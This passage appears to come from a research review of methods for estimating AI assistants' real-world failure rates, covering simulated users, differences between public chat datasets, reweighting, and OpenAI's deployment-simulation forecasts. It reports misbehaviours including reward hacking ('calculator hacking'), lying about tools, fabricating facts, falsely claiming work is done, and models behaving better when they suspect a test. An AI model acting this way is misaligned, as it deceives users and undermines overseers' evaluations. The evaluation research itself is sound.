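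This is why studies of mental health crises use simulated patients, and why Anthropic's auditing tool Petri has a model play difficult users. It is also an argument for including minors, because simulating a 13-year-old may be the least harmful way to find out how an assistant treats one. *PersonaFactory*, however, excludes minors on ethical grounds.

Simulation also lets a researcher change one trait and keep the rest constant. In a log, teenagers and adults ask about different things, so a difference in failure rates could come from the questions rather than from age. With simulated users, the researcher can have a teenager and an adult ask for the same diet plan.

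However, *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) warns that changing one thing in a simulation can unintentionally change others. Suppose researchers test whether a warmer assistant keeps people talking longer. The model simulating the user may play a lonelier person with the warm version, so the users differ as well as the assistants. The paper suggests measuring something the change couldn't have affected, such as the user's age. If that also differs between versions, the comparison is unsound. Specifying the relevant traits in the persona reduced the problem substantially.

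To compare assistants, Zhou and colleagues recommend running simulators on all the tasks and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard ones, to see whether the assistants' ranking stays the same. This works for tasks like booking flights, but not for conversations with people in crisis, because researchers can't ask volunteers to experience one.

### Why simulation can't show how common a problem is

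A simulation can estimate how often an assistant fails within a group of users, but not the group's share of real traffic, because the researcher chose the shares in the simulation. Model A in the invented example at the start fails in 2% of conversations with distressed users and 0.1% of the rest. If half of the personas are in distress, the simulation will give an overall failure rate of 1.05%. If 1% are, it will give 0.12%. The true rate was 0.29%, and simulating a million more conversations would not bring either figure closer to it.

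Matching the personas to a census doesn't solve this, because no census counts how many chatbot conversations come from people in distress. That share has to be estimated from logs or surveys, which have gaps, and any error in it multiplies the simulator's error. If the share is too low by a factor of 3 and the simulated failure rate is too low by a factor of 1.6, the estimated number of failures in that group will be too low by a factor of 4.8.

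## How different the public datasets are, and how far reweighting helps

Anyone who runs a simulation has to decide how common each kind of user is. Outside researchers often estimate this from public chat logs, but the estimates vary from one log to another. Suh and Chang measured how much the datasets differ by training a simple classifier to tell which dataset a conversation came from. If all the datasets were random samples of the same traffic, the classifier would do no better than chance.

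### Telling the datasets apart

The test comes from computer vision, where Torralba and Efros showed in 2011 that software could often identify which dataset an image came from. Suh and Chang applied it to seven conversation datasets: both WildChat releases, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the 2025 Arena votes, ShareGPT, ShareChat and HH-RLHF. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to hold the HH-RLHF conversations, with some asking for ordinary help and others trying to provoke harmful replies.

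Suh and Chang kept only English conversations, removed duplicates and common templates, and drew 50,000 conversations from each dataset. They used a language model to turn each conversation into a list of numbers, then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from those numbers which dataset it came from. They used 40,000 conversations per dataset for training and tested the classifier on 7,000 others.

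Suh and Chang removed two kinds of clues that would have made the task too easy. They deleted traces of privacy software, such as the name placeholders in 28% of LMSYS conversations and the tags for removed details, links or dates in half of ShareChat's. They also hid the assistant's replies, because their style can reveal which model wrote them. In a version of the test with three datasets, the classifier was right 72.5% of the time with both kinds of clues removed. Restoring the privacy traces raised this to 78.7%, and showing the replies raised it to 94.2%.

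With all seven datasets and both controls, the classifier named the right source 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. It recognised 86.0% of the HH-RLHF conversations but only 25.7% of those from the later WildChat release, which it often confused with the first release. It could also tell closely related datasets apart. When it chose between two datasets, where guessing would give 50%, it was right 62.8% of the time for the two WildChat releases, 77.4% for LMSYS and the Arena votes, and 86.8% for ShareGPT and ShareChat. For ShareGPT and HH-RLHF, which have much less in common, it was right 97.1% of the time.

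Most of the evidence that distinguishes the datasets is in the user's opening message. In the three-dataset test, that message alone gave 68.8% accuracy, while the number of turns and words gave 38.8%, not much better than guessing. Users in the different datasets therefore make different requests, or word them differently. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* describes LMSYS as having more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, and WildChat as having more complex instructions. The classifier may be partly detecting these differences.

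The test can't show why the datasets differ, because recruitment, incentives, dates and assistants all vary together. Some of the clues may also be trivial. For example, a question about a film released in 2025 can't come from LMSYS, which ends in 2023, but we learn little from that about how LMSYS users behave.

### What people ask for in each dataset

Suh and Chang also had a GPT model sort conversations from the first WildChat release, LMSYS and ShareGPT into categories. The categories come from the AI Observatory, a public project that pooled 24,521 conversations from seven earlier datasets, according to Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. The table shows the share of conversations that include each type of task, and the shares for some of the topics and one type of follow-up.

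| Conversations that include | WildChat | LMSYS | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating content | 77.4% | 57.3% | 79.5% |
| Retrieving information | 33.5% | 42.0% | 57.8% |
| Analysing information | 35.0% | 33.2% | 53.2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 29.0% | 28.9% | 57.4% |
| Editing and formatting | 24.6% | 17.2% | 38.2% |
| Reasoning | 8.6% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| Translation | 4.7% | 2.5% | 4.4% |
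| Role-play | 3.0% | 9.3% | 7.6% |
| No clear task | 10.9% | 10.4% | 12.7% |
| Topic: technology | 45.3% | 46.5% | 66.1% |
| Topic: arts and entertainment | 62.1% | 36.3% | 43.0% |
| Topic: health and relationships | 37.3% | 35.3% | 36.1% |
| Topic: adult or illicit content | 4.6% | 10.4% | 1.8% |
| Follow-up: building on an earlier task | 30.2% | 22.4% | 60.5% |

A conversation can belong to several categories. Adding up the nine task rows gives an average of 3.3 labels per conversation in ShareGPT, 2.3 in WildChat and 2.1 in LMSYS. ShareGPT's shares are therefore high partly because its conversations include more kinds of tasks, since its users build on earlier requests twice as often as WildChat users do.

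Role-play is three times as common in LMSYS as in WildChat, and adult or illicit content is more than twice as common. This is surprising because OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged user messages more often in WildChat. The two comparisons probably used different versions of WildChat. Suh and Chang's copy of the first release started with 837,989 conversations, about 200,000 fewer than WildChat's creators describe, so the toxic conversations had probably already been removed. The 3.0% figure for role-play could therefore be well below the true share among WildChat's users.

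### Matching the categories

If categories like these captured every difference between the datasets, the classifier would do no better than chance once each category was equally common in both. Suh and Chang tested this with three pairs of datasets. From each pair, they selected two subsets of equal size in which each type of task was equally common. They then also matched topics, types of follow-up and length (the average number of turns and words), and trained a new classifier each time.

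| Pair | Accuracy before matching | After matching task and topic | After matching task, topic, follow-up and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat and LMSYS | 78.7% | 75.4% | 74.9% |
| WildChat and ShareGPT | 86.2% | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| LMSYS and ShareGPT | 83.4% | 79.9% | 77.4% |

Guessing would give 50%, so most of the difference remains after a drop of 3 to 6 points. Some of that drop may come from the smaller training set, since matching discards conversations that don't fit.

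Matching in the other direction worked much better. When Suh and Chang selected conversations so that the classifier's scores had similar distributions in both datasets, the mix of categories also became more similar. For LMSYS and ShareGPT, the gap in types of task shrank from 13.05 points to 1.57, close to the 1.27 they would expect between two random halves of one dataset. The classifier evidently detects much of what the categories describe, along with a good deal that they don't.

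Some of that extra information may lie in combinations of categories, which the matching didn't equalise. Two subsets can have equal shares of role-play and of health questions even if only one of them contains role-play about health. Opinion surveys have the same problem. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) compared a survey of attitudes to AI with the world's population, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The survey scored 0.99 for gender, but only 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age.

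The classifier could be relying on spelling or phrasing habits that don't affect the reply, so none of this shows that an assistant would fail more often on one dataset than on another. Simulated users provide better evidence that the differences matter.

### What simulated users inherit

Suh and Chang trained one simulated user on each of the seven datasets, starting from the same base model each time. They then had each simulator ask an assistant for help with the same 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, five times per problem. The simulator had to explain the problem in messages of 3 to 25 words without copying the text, and the assistant could reply at most eight times. These rules probably explain the low scores in the table.

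| Simulator's training data | Problems solved by Qwen2.5-14B | Problems solved by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| WildChat, later release | 16.2% | 13.8% |
| LMSYS | 18.2% | 17.6% |
| Arena votes | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| ShareChat | 26.8% | 22.0% |
| ShareGPT | 24.8% | 14.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 12.6% | 9.8% |

The same assistant solved 9.6% of the problems with one simulator and 26.8% with another, a gap far larger than the margins of error of about 3 to 4 points. The two assistants were nearly equal with the first WildChat simulator, but Qwen was 10 points ahead with the ShareGPT one.

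The ranking of the assistants was more consistent than their scores. On these problems and a second set of programming tasks, Qwen scored higher in 13 of 14 comparisons, and the difference in the other was within the margin of error. A developer could reasonably conclude that Qwen was the better assistant for these tasks, but could not tell from these results how often it would succeed with real users.

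The simulators' messages also carried traces of their training data when they pursued the same goals with the same assistant. Given two candidate datasets, a classifier trained only on real conversations correctly picked the one a simulator had learned from 59–75% of the time. The assistant left hardly any trace in what the simulated user typed. Given only the user's side of conversations with at least two user messages, classifiers correctly picked which of two assistants had replied in just 51–55% of cases on average. Simulated users that hardly adapt to the assistant are poorly suited to testing for failures that develop over several turns.

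### How reweighting works

The simplest method of reweighting is post-stratification, in which the researcher divides the sample into groups and gives every record in a group the same weight:

*weight = (group's share of the target population) / (group's share of the sample)*

Suppose 20 of 1,000 public conversations come from users in distress, but such conversations should make up 20%. Each of the 20 gets a weight of 0.20/0.02, or 10. Each of the other 980 gets 0.80/0.98, or about 0.816. The weights still add up to 1,000, and conversations from distressed users now account for 200 of that total.

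The mix is now right, but the estimate is less precise because a few records count for so much. Researchers often measure this loss with a formula published by the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965:

*effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)*

In the example, this is 1,000² / (20 × 10² + 980 × 0.816²), or about 377. The weighted sample carries roughly as much information as 377 randomly drawn conversations.

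Hadfield and Konya explain that having too few records from a group reduces precision much more than having too many. If the sample had instead contained 200 conversations from a group that should make up 2%, its share would also have been off by 18 percentage points. But the effective sample size would have been about 832, because reweighting only needs to give the surplus records less weight.

### Why 377 is too optimistic

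Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to what the researcher is measuring, as noted in the paper on *balance* (2023), a software package for weighting surveys. In safety research they are usually related. For example, researchers give distressed users more weight because assistants may fail them more often.

In the invented example at the start, model A failed in 2% of conversations with distressed users and 0.1% of the rest. If distressed users made up 20% of traffic, its overall failure rate would be 0.48%. The weighted estimate of that rate would be about as precise as one from a random sample of only 120 conversations.

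In about two-thirds of such samples, none of the 20 distressed conversations would contain a failure, and the estimate would usually be 0.2% or less. A single failure among the 20 would raise it to 1% or more. The estimate would be right on average but seldom close to 0.48%.

The sample's evidence about distressed users still comes from just 20 conversations. If none of them contained a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate for that group would be about 14%, and the group alone could add 2.8 percentage points to the overall rate. Applying the rule of three to the effective sample size of 377 would give an overall limit of only 0.8%. The uncertainty is even greater if three or four people wrote all 20 conversations.

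One response is to limit the weights. *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (Barratt, Angeris and Boyd, 2020) describes a method that can keep every weight between, say, half and twice the average. With that limit, the estimate in the example would be steadier, because the effective sample size would rise to about 980. But much of the original bias would remain, because the 20 conversations would count for only 4% of the total instead of 20%. The estimate for model A would average 0.18%, which is too low by a factor of 2.7.

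Researchers can at least make such problems visible. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends reporting the effective sample size and the largest share of the total weight held by any one record. *proxymate* (2026) adds a check on whether the weighting has brought the sample closer to the target. Safety studies should also report the unweighted number of records in each important group.

### What no weight can fix

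If a group has no records in the sample, the formula for its weight divides by zero. Hadfield and Konya handle this by calculating over the groups that are present, so the result describes only those groups. Suppose minors account for 5% of an assistant's conversations and a dataset has none of them. If the failure rate among adults is 0.2%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.19% to 5.19%. Only evidence from another source about how the assistant treats minors can narrow that range.

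Reweighting also can't correct for differences within a category. Suppose role-play is mostly sexual scenes on LMSYS and mostly job interview practice on ChatGPT. Reweighting LMSYS to match ChatGPT's share of role-play would still leave mostly sexual scenes in that category. Suh and Chang's matching test suggests that such differences are widespread, since their datasets were still easy to tell apart after the categories were matched.

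Smaller groups would help, for instance by separating sexual role-play from interview practice, but as groups get smaller, some will have too few records or none. Hadfield and Konya divide the world's population into 2,699 combinations of country, gender and age. Even a perfectly planned survey of 1,000 people could score only about 0.79 on their scale, because most combinations would have no respondents. Researchers should therefore split groups only where they expect the assistant to behave differently.

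### Which shares to aim for

Reweighting also requires the true shares, which are uncertain for chatbots, partly because they change quickly. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, examined the latest edition of OpenAI's Signals data. Between July 2024 and September 2026, writing fell from 34.1% of requests to 21.4%. Help with programming, maths and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%, and requests for images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%. A researcher who used the 2024 shares for current traffic would give technical requests about three times too much weight. Williams and colleagues warn about their own forecasts that new tools, world events and the season can all shift usage.

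The shares also depend on how topics are defined. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyses a year of ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in panel of Americans. Health and medicine was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, but the share rose to 22% when a classifier checked every conversation for any health content, including emotional support. Using the broader definition would more than double the weight for health conversations.

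The public datasets vary even more. Suh and Chang found health or relationships in over a third of the conversations in both WildChat and ShareGPT, whereas Ceraolo and colleagues classed only 2.7% of questions from the same two sources as health and medicine. Suh and Chang used a broader category and counted a conversation if any part of it touched on the subject.

To reweight a sample, a researcher must label it in the same way as the target. OpenAI assigns each message a single topic, while Suh and Chang allow several categories per conversation, so dividing OpenAI's shares by theirs would produce meaningless weights. Rijo reports that OpenAI publishes its full labelling instructions with the data. Anyone can apply them to WildChat or ShareChat, though a different labelling model may produce different labels.

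Some groups are hard to identify from conversations. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) says that measures based on chat logs tend to assign too many chats to generic activities that many occupations share. A request to summarise a document could come from a nurse or a lawyer, so logs are a poor source for estimating the share of nurses. Even a good survey of nurses would count people instead of conversations.

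Since the true shares are uncertain, it makes sense to try several. For model A, the overall failure rate is 0.29% if 10% of users are distressed and 0.48% if 20% are. Publishing that range is more honest than choosing one share and reporting a narrow margin of error around it.

### Letting a classifier choose the conversations

A classifier can assign weights without predefined groups. The researcher trains it to distinguish target conversations from available ones, and it then estimates the probability *s* that each available conversation belongs to the target. The weight is *s*/(1 − *s*), so a probability of 50% gives a weight of 1 and a probability of 90% gives a weight of 9. Because the classifier uses the text itself, it can account for differences that categories miss.

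Suh and Chang used this method to choose training data for simulated users. They treated each of the seven datasets in turn as the target and pooled the other six. They drew conversations from this pool either at random or in proportion to their weights, and trained a simulator on each selection. They then measured each simulator's perplexity on the user's messages in the target dataset; lower perplexity means better predictions.

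The weighted selection did better than a random selection of the same size for all seven targets, and better than one twice as large for three of them. With HH-RLHF as the target, perplexity fell from 5.36 to 5.14, compared with 5.26 for twice as many random conversations.

A simulator trained on HH-RLHF's own conversations, also with twice as much data as the weighted selection, reached 4.53. Choosing well among the other datasets therefore closed only about a quarter of the gap, even though HH-RLHF was one of the targets that gained most. The method can't find conversations that the pool doesn't contain. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) describes how, when the mismatch is severe, the classifier marks only a few records as relevant, which shrinks the effective sample size.

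Suh and Chang also didn't test whether reweighting improves estimates of an assistant's failure rate, and better prediction of users' wording doesn't guarantee that it does. Their study covers only English conversations, so the method might work less well for a target with many languages. They don't show that any of the seven datasets is representative, so they may have moved one unrepresentative sample closer to another.

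Reweighting a public dataset to better match ChatGPT's traffic would require a classifier trained on ChatGPT's private logs, which outsiders don't have. OpenAI could train one, use it to assign a weight to every conversation in WildChat, and publish those weights without releasing any of its logs. The effective sample size after reweighting would show how much of WildChat remains useful for studying ChatGPT.

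## Checking public chats against ChatGPT's real failure rates

Outsiders can measure a model's failure rate on WildChat, but they can't tell how far it is from the rate on ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers can, because they have ChatGPT's logs. They had several of the company's models reply to user messages from WildChat, measured how often the replies were bad, and compared those rates with the same models' failure rates on ChatGPT.

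### How deployment simulation works

The comparison grew out of a method for forecasting how a new model will behave. Williams and colleagues call it deployment simulation. It relies on resampling, which means keeping the start of a recorded conversation and having a different model write the next reply. It has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. They keep everything up to and including each chosen message and delete the rest.
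2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply for every tracked kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Eleven of the 20 categories tracked cover harmful content and unhealthy relationships with users, such as sexual material, help with violence and encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

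In the earlier invented conversation about a father's blood pressure, the new model might be given the daughter's last message to answer, where she says he feels weak and asks if it can wait until Monday. Her words would be real, unlike a simulated user's. But the older model wrote the earlier replies, so the test can't show whether the new model would have sent the father to hospital at the start. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

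Real openings also make the test hard for a model to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, labelled as tests 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly all of the conventional tests.

### How good the forecasts were with ChatGPT's own traffic

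The strictest test was a forecast for GPT-5.4, based on conversations with GPT-5.2. The table gives rates for six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Multiplicative error of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
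| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The method correctly forecast a threefold rise in lying about tools. But overall it was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need warning of large changes, so the method is still useful to them. Outsiders don't know the previous model's rates, so they can't use the simpler assumption.

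Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They revised these forecasts after the release, having improved the simulation but before looking at the results. They later corrected two mistakes in the comparison, and both corrections made their method look worse.

### Replacing ChatGPT's traffic with WildChat

For the public version of the test, Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply. Failure rates estimated from these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT traffic. If the WildChat estimate is 10 failures per 100,000 replies, an error of that size means the real rate is about 4 or 24.

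The estimates are closer to the real rates than one might expect from conversations that were two to three years old and took place with a free chatbot on a website for developers. In most categories, the average error was below a factor of three. A regulator could use them to distinguish a failure that affects one reply in a thousand from one that affects one in 100,000.

WildChat was less useful for choosing between models. It correctly predicted which of two GPT-5-series models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic got the direction right for 20 of 27 changes in harmful content (74%). The two figures cover different sets of categories, so the comparison is rough.

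Some of these choices were almost impossible. For example, GPT-5.1 produced disallowed graphic violence in 11.3 of every 100,000 replies and GPT-5.2 in 11.4. A sample of this size can also get larger differences wrong. If two models fail 10 and 15 times per 100,000 replies, a perfectly representative sample of 100,000 replies from each would still rank them wrongly about one time in six. A larger WildChat sample would therefore help somewhat, but it wouldn't correct for the difference in users.

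### The companion study

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added two older models, o3 and GPT-5, to the three above. The correlation between the WildChat rates and the real ones was 0.65. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 for forecasts from ChatGPT's own traffic, though for a different set of models.

The WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate 95% of the time. An estimate of 10 failures per 100,000 replies could therefore correspond to a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110. The estimates still correlate clearly with the real rates because failure rates across categories span four orders of magnitude.

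Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models within each category, once by their WildChat rates and once by their real rates. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 means the same order in every category and 0 means no relation. WildChat rates therefore reflect real differences between models as well as which failures are common in all of them.

The post's figures don't quite match the paper's. The post puts WildChat's errors at 1.86 times those of forecasts from ChatGPT traffic, whereas dividing the paper's two averages gives 1.4. It attributes such differences to the additional models. The post also adds a category for biological risks and leaves out those for sexual content involving minors and the model's awareness of being tested. The two studies share most of their data and methods, so the post doesn't independently confirm the paper's results.

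### Grading without the model's reasoning

OpenAI's graders can read the private reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and outsiders usually can't. This access seems essential for grading some categories. For example, OpenAI counts a fact as fabricated only if the model's reasoning indicates that it isn't true, so someone who reads only the answer can find a false statement but can't tell whether it was a fabrication or a mistake.

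The loss was smaller than that suggests. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error of the WildChat estimates for misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper, which could be due to chance, and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the companion post. The one large exception was concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

Insiders may be losing some of this advantage too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain signs of misbehaviour, so a grader that relies on the reasoning could miss more misbehaviour on ChatGPT as well as on WildChat.

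### Calculator hacking: a new failure on old prompts

Old conversations can reveal new kinds of failure. One example is calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for something. None of the models that first answered WildChat's users did this. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns a trick that earns a good score in training without doing what its developers wanted.

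When GPT-5.1 answered the same users, it showed the fault about as often as it did on ChatGPT. Old prompts can expose a new fault because the fault lies in the model, and the prompt only has to trigger it. For example, people were already asking chatbots to do arithmetic in 2023. But a conversation with no files can't reveal that an assistant deletes the wrong ones.

Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit, run on simulated conversations, would have discovered calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. They call this limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. Calculator hacking was the most frequent misalignment they measured in GPT-5.1, and they knew about it before they ran the audit, so we can't infer that the audit would catch a rare failure that nobody has seen before.

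### When the prompts are right and the test environment is wrong

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given an estimate that was off by a factor of 3.

The forecast could have failed because people asked GPT-5.4 different things, or because the test system differed from the live one. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by having GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own ChatGPT conversations. Since these prompts came from its real users, any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the test environment. To measure the effect of the prompts, they compared the replies GPT-5.4 gave to its own users' prompts in simulation with those it gave to prompts from GPT-5.2's users.

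The test environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If it had matched the live system perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was a difference in how the test system generated replies, which they have since fixed. Tool results are harder to reproduce, because a web search repeated months later returns different pages.

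Even a perfectly representative set of prompts can therefore give a badly wrong failure rate. This is a bigger problem for outside researchers than for OpenAI. Sheahan and Carroll ran WildChat's prompts through the same safety systems as ChatGPT, but most outside researchers would have to use the API, where Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved worse. Outsiders who repeat the WildChat test should expect larger errors than the published ones.

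OpenAI now uses the method in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, after piloting it with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still described the process as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. The card's forecasts covered the model without ChatGPT's other safeguards, so OpenAI expected the real rates of harmful content to be lower.

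By July the simulation was more accurate. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 redo its own conversations, the typical error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misalignment, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI also began comparing the new model's simulated rates with the old model's simulated rates instead of its real ones. If the test environment halves both rates, the comparison is still correct.

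This doesn't help when the environment hides a behaviour almost completely. OpenAI reports that the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking, but that is reassuring only if the improved system no longer has the fault that hid about 95% of the calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. OpenAI also could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

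### Agentic use

WildChat's weakest results were in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agentic use:

- misrepresenting whether work is complete
- promising to work in the background
- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- concealing uncertainty.

They report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. A multiplicative error can't be less than 1, so the six would average at least 37, and all eight would average at least 28. The two figures must come from different calculations, but the post doesn't explain how they differ.

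A separate statistical test also found significantly larger errors in the six categories, but it gives more weight to common failures, and four of the six were the most common failures in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic. WildChat is probably worse at predicting agentic failures, but the 37 is not a reliable measure of how much worse.

The real gap may also be larger than this test could show, because the comparison used ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which involve far less agentic work than traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in one of Sheahan and Carroll's samples had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, each depending on the files and services it finds.

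OpenAI has tried to simulate such work with about 120,000 Codex tasks from its own employees. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so another model simulates the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues gave this tool simulator the task's original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

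A judge model then compared one real and one simulated continuation of each task and picked the one it rated more likely to be real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it used all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An outsider starting from WildChat has none of this material.

Simulations of later models have been less realistic. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 internal coding tasks, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning indicated that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Part of that gap comes from differences between models, because several different models produced the original traffic.

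If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, the simulation will make it look safer than it is. To check for this, OpenAI removed every task in which either model wrote that it suspected a test. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol before the removal and about 57% fewer after it. The check can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down. OpenAI also warns that tasks from its own staff do not directly measure safety among its customers.

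### Why WildChat agrees with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also tested models from other companies, whose private logs they couldn't see. They sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag replies containing anything it judged misaligned. They gave it no list of categories, since companies disagree about what a model may output.

The resulting ranking was similar to one from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. Petri works very differently, inventing many-turn conversations that try to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving people or undermining human oversight. For the eleven models in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.97, and the two methods ordered 53 of the 55 possible pairs the same way.

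Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. A model that behaves well in ordinary chats may also tend to behave well when the stakes are high, in which case WildChat is an easy way to test both. Or ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, may largely determine Petri's overall score. The agreement would then be weak evidence about high-stakes behaviour, and Petri's score would be a less specific measure of that behaviour than it appears.

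Release dates could also explain some of the agreement. If newer models generally do better on both tests, the two rankings will match even if the tests measure different things. Comparing models released at about the same time would help to check this. To tell Sheahan and Carroll's explanations apart, researchers could rank the models only on Petri's most serious scenarios and see whether that ranking still matches the one from WildChat.

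Another concern is that the judge, an OpenAI model, may favour replies from OpenAI's other models, which share its policies. Sheahan and Carroll compare this to "marking its own homework". Using o3 as the judge reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from Anthropic or Google would have been a better check.

The Petri comparison covers models from several companies, which probably differ more than successive versions of one model. It also counts any kind of problem, so each model has far more failures to compare than in a single rare category. These differences may explain why the correlation there is 0.97 while accuracy within the GPT-5 series is only 63.9%. WildChat seems to be useful for ranking very different models overall but poor for telling whether the latest update made one particular failure more common.

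### The limits of OpenAI's comparison traffic

All of these errors are measured against one selected part of ChatGPT's traffic. That part leaves out API use, Codex and OpenAI's own employees, as well as the Temporary Chats, business accounts, attachments and training opt-outs mentioned at the start. It also covers only models that reason before they answer, which are the GPT-5 series' Thinking models and, in the companion study, o3.

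Some of these exclusions remove the same people from both sides of the comparison. WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations published, and the ChatGPT users let OpenAI learn from theirs, if only by leaving a default setting unchanged. People who would do neither are missing from both datasets, so the two failure rates could match exactly and still be wrong for those people.

To illustrate the possible effect with made-up numbers, suppose the excluded conversations are a quarter of ChatGPT's traffic and the assistant fails four times as often in them. The real failure rate would then be 1.75 times the one OpenAI measured. If the WildChat estimate was 2.44 times lower than OpenAI's measured rate, it would be about 4.3 times lower than the rate for the full traffic. The error could also shrink if the assistant failed less often in the excluded conversations or if the WildChat estimate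 was too high.

The same grader labels the WildChat and ChatGPT replies, so comparing them can't reveal grader errors that affect both equally. If the grader missed half of all lies in both datasets, the estimates would match, but both would be half the true rate. OpenAI says it validated the graders for its system cards, but that the one for fabricated facts is less precise. Removing personal details from conversations may also cause false alarms in that category. An error that affects only one dataset could make WildChat look better or worse than it is.

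None of these tests can measure very rare failures. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If 100,000 WildChat conversations contain no failures, the rule of three excludes only rates above about three in 100,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, like the one described at the start, would almost certainly be missing from that sample, yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce ten of them daily. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling more of the riskier conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, but this works only if the researchers can guess which conversations are risky.

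### Repeating the test at other companies

The comparison with real failure rates covers only OpenAI's models, and WildChat may suit those models unusually well. Its conversations contain replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a newer OpenAI model continues from its predecessors' replies, while Claude or Gemini would continue from another company's. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat would predict other companies' failure rates as accurately, and they ask those companies to check.

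Anthropic and Google could make this comparison without releasing any conversations. They would run the same 100,000 WildChat conversations through their own models, grade the replies, and publish the failure rates beside those from their logs. Outside researchers can run and grade the WildChat conversations on any model with an API, but they can't calculate how far the resulting rates are from the real ones unless the companies publish those.

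The outside assessors now working inside OpenAI could improve the original test if they got access to the logs. They could use another company's model to grade the same replies, or compare WildChat with the business and API traffic that Williams and colleagues left out. They could also repeat the test with ShareChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M to see whether either is closer to ChatGPT's real failure rates than WildChat is.

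## Mental health crises: one risk seen through several sources

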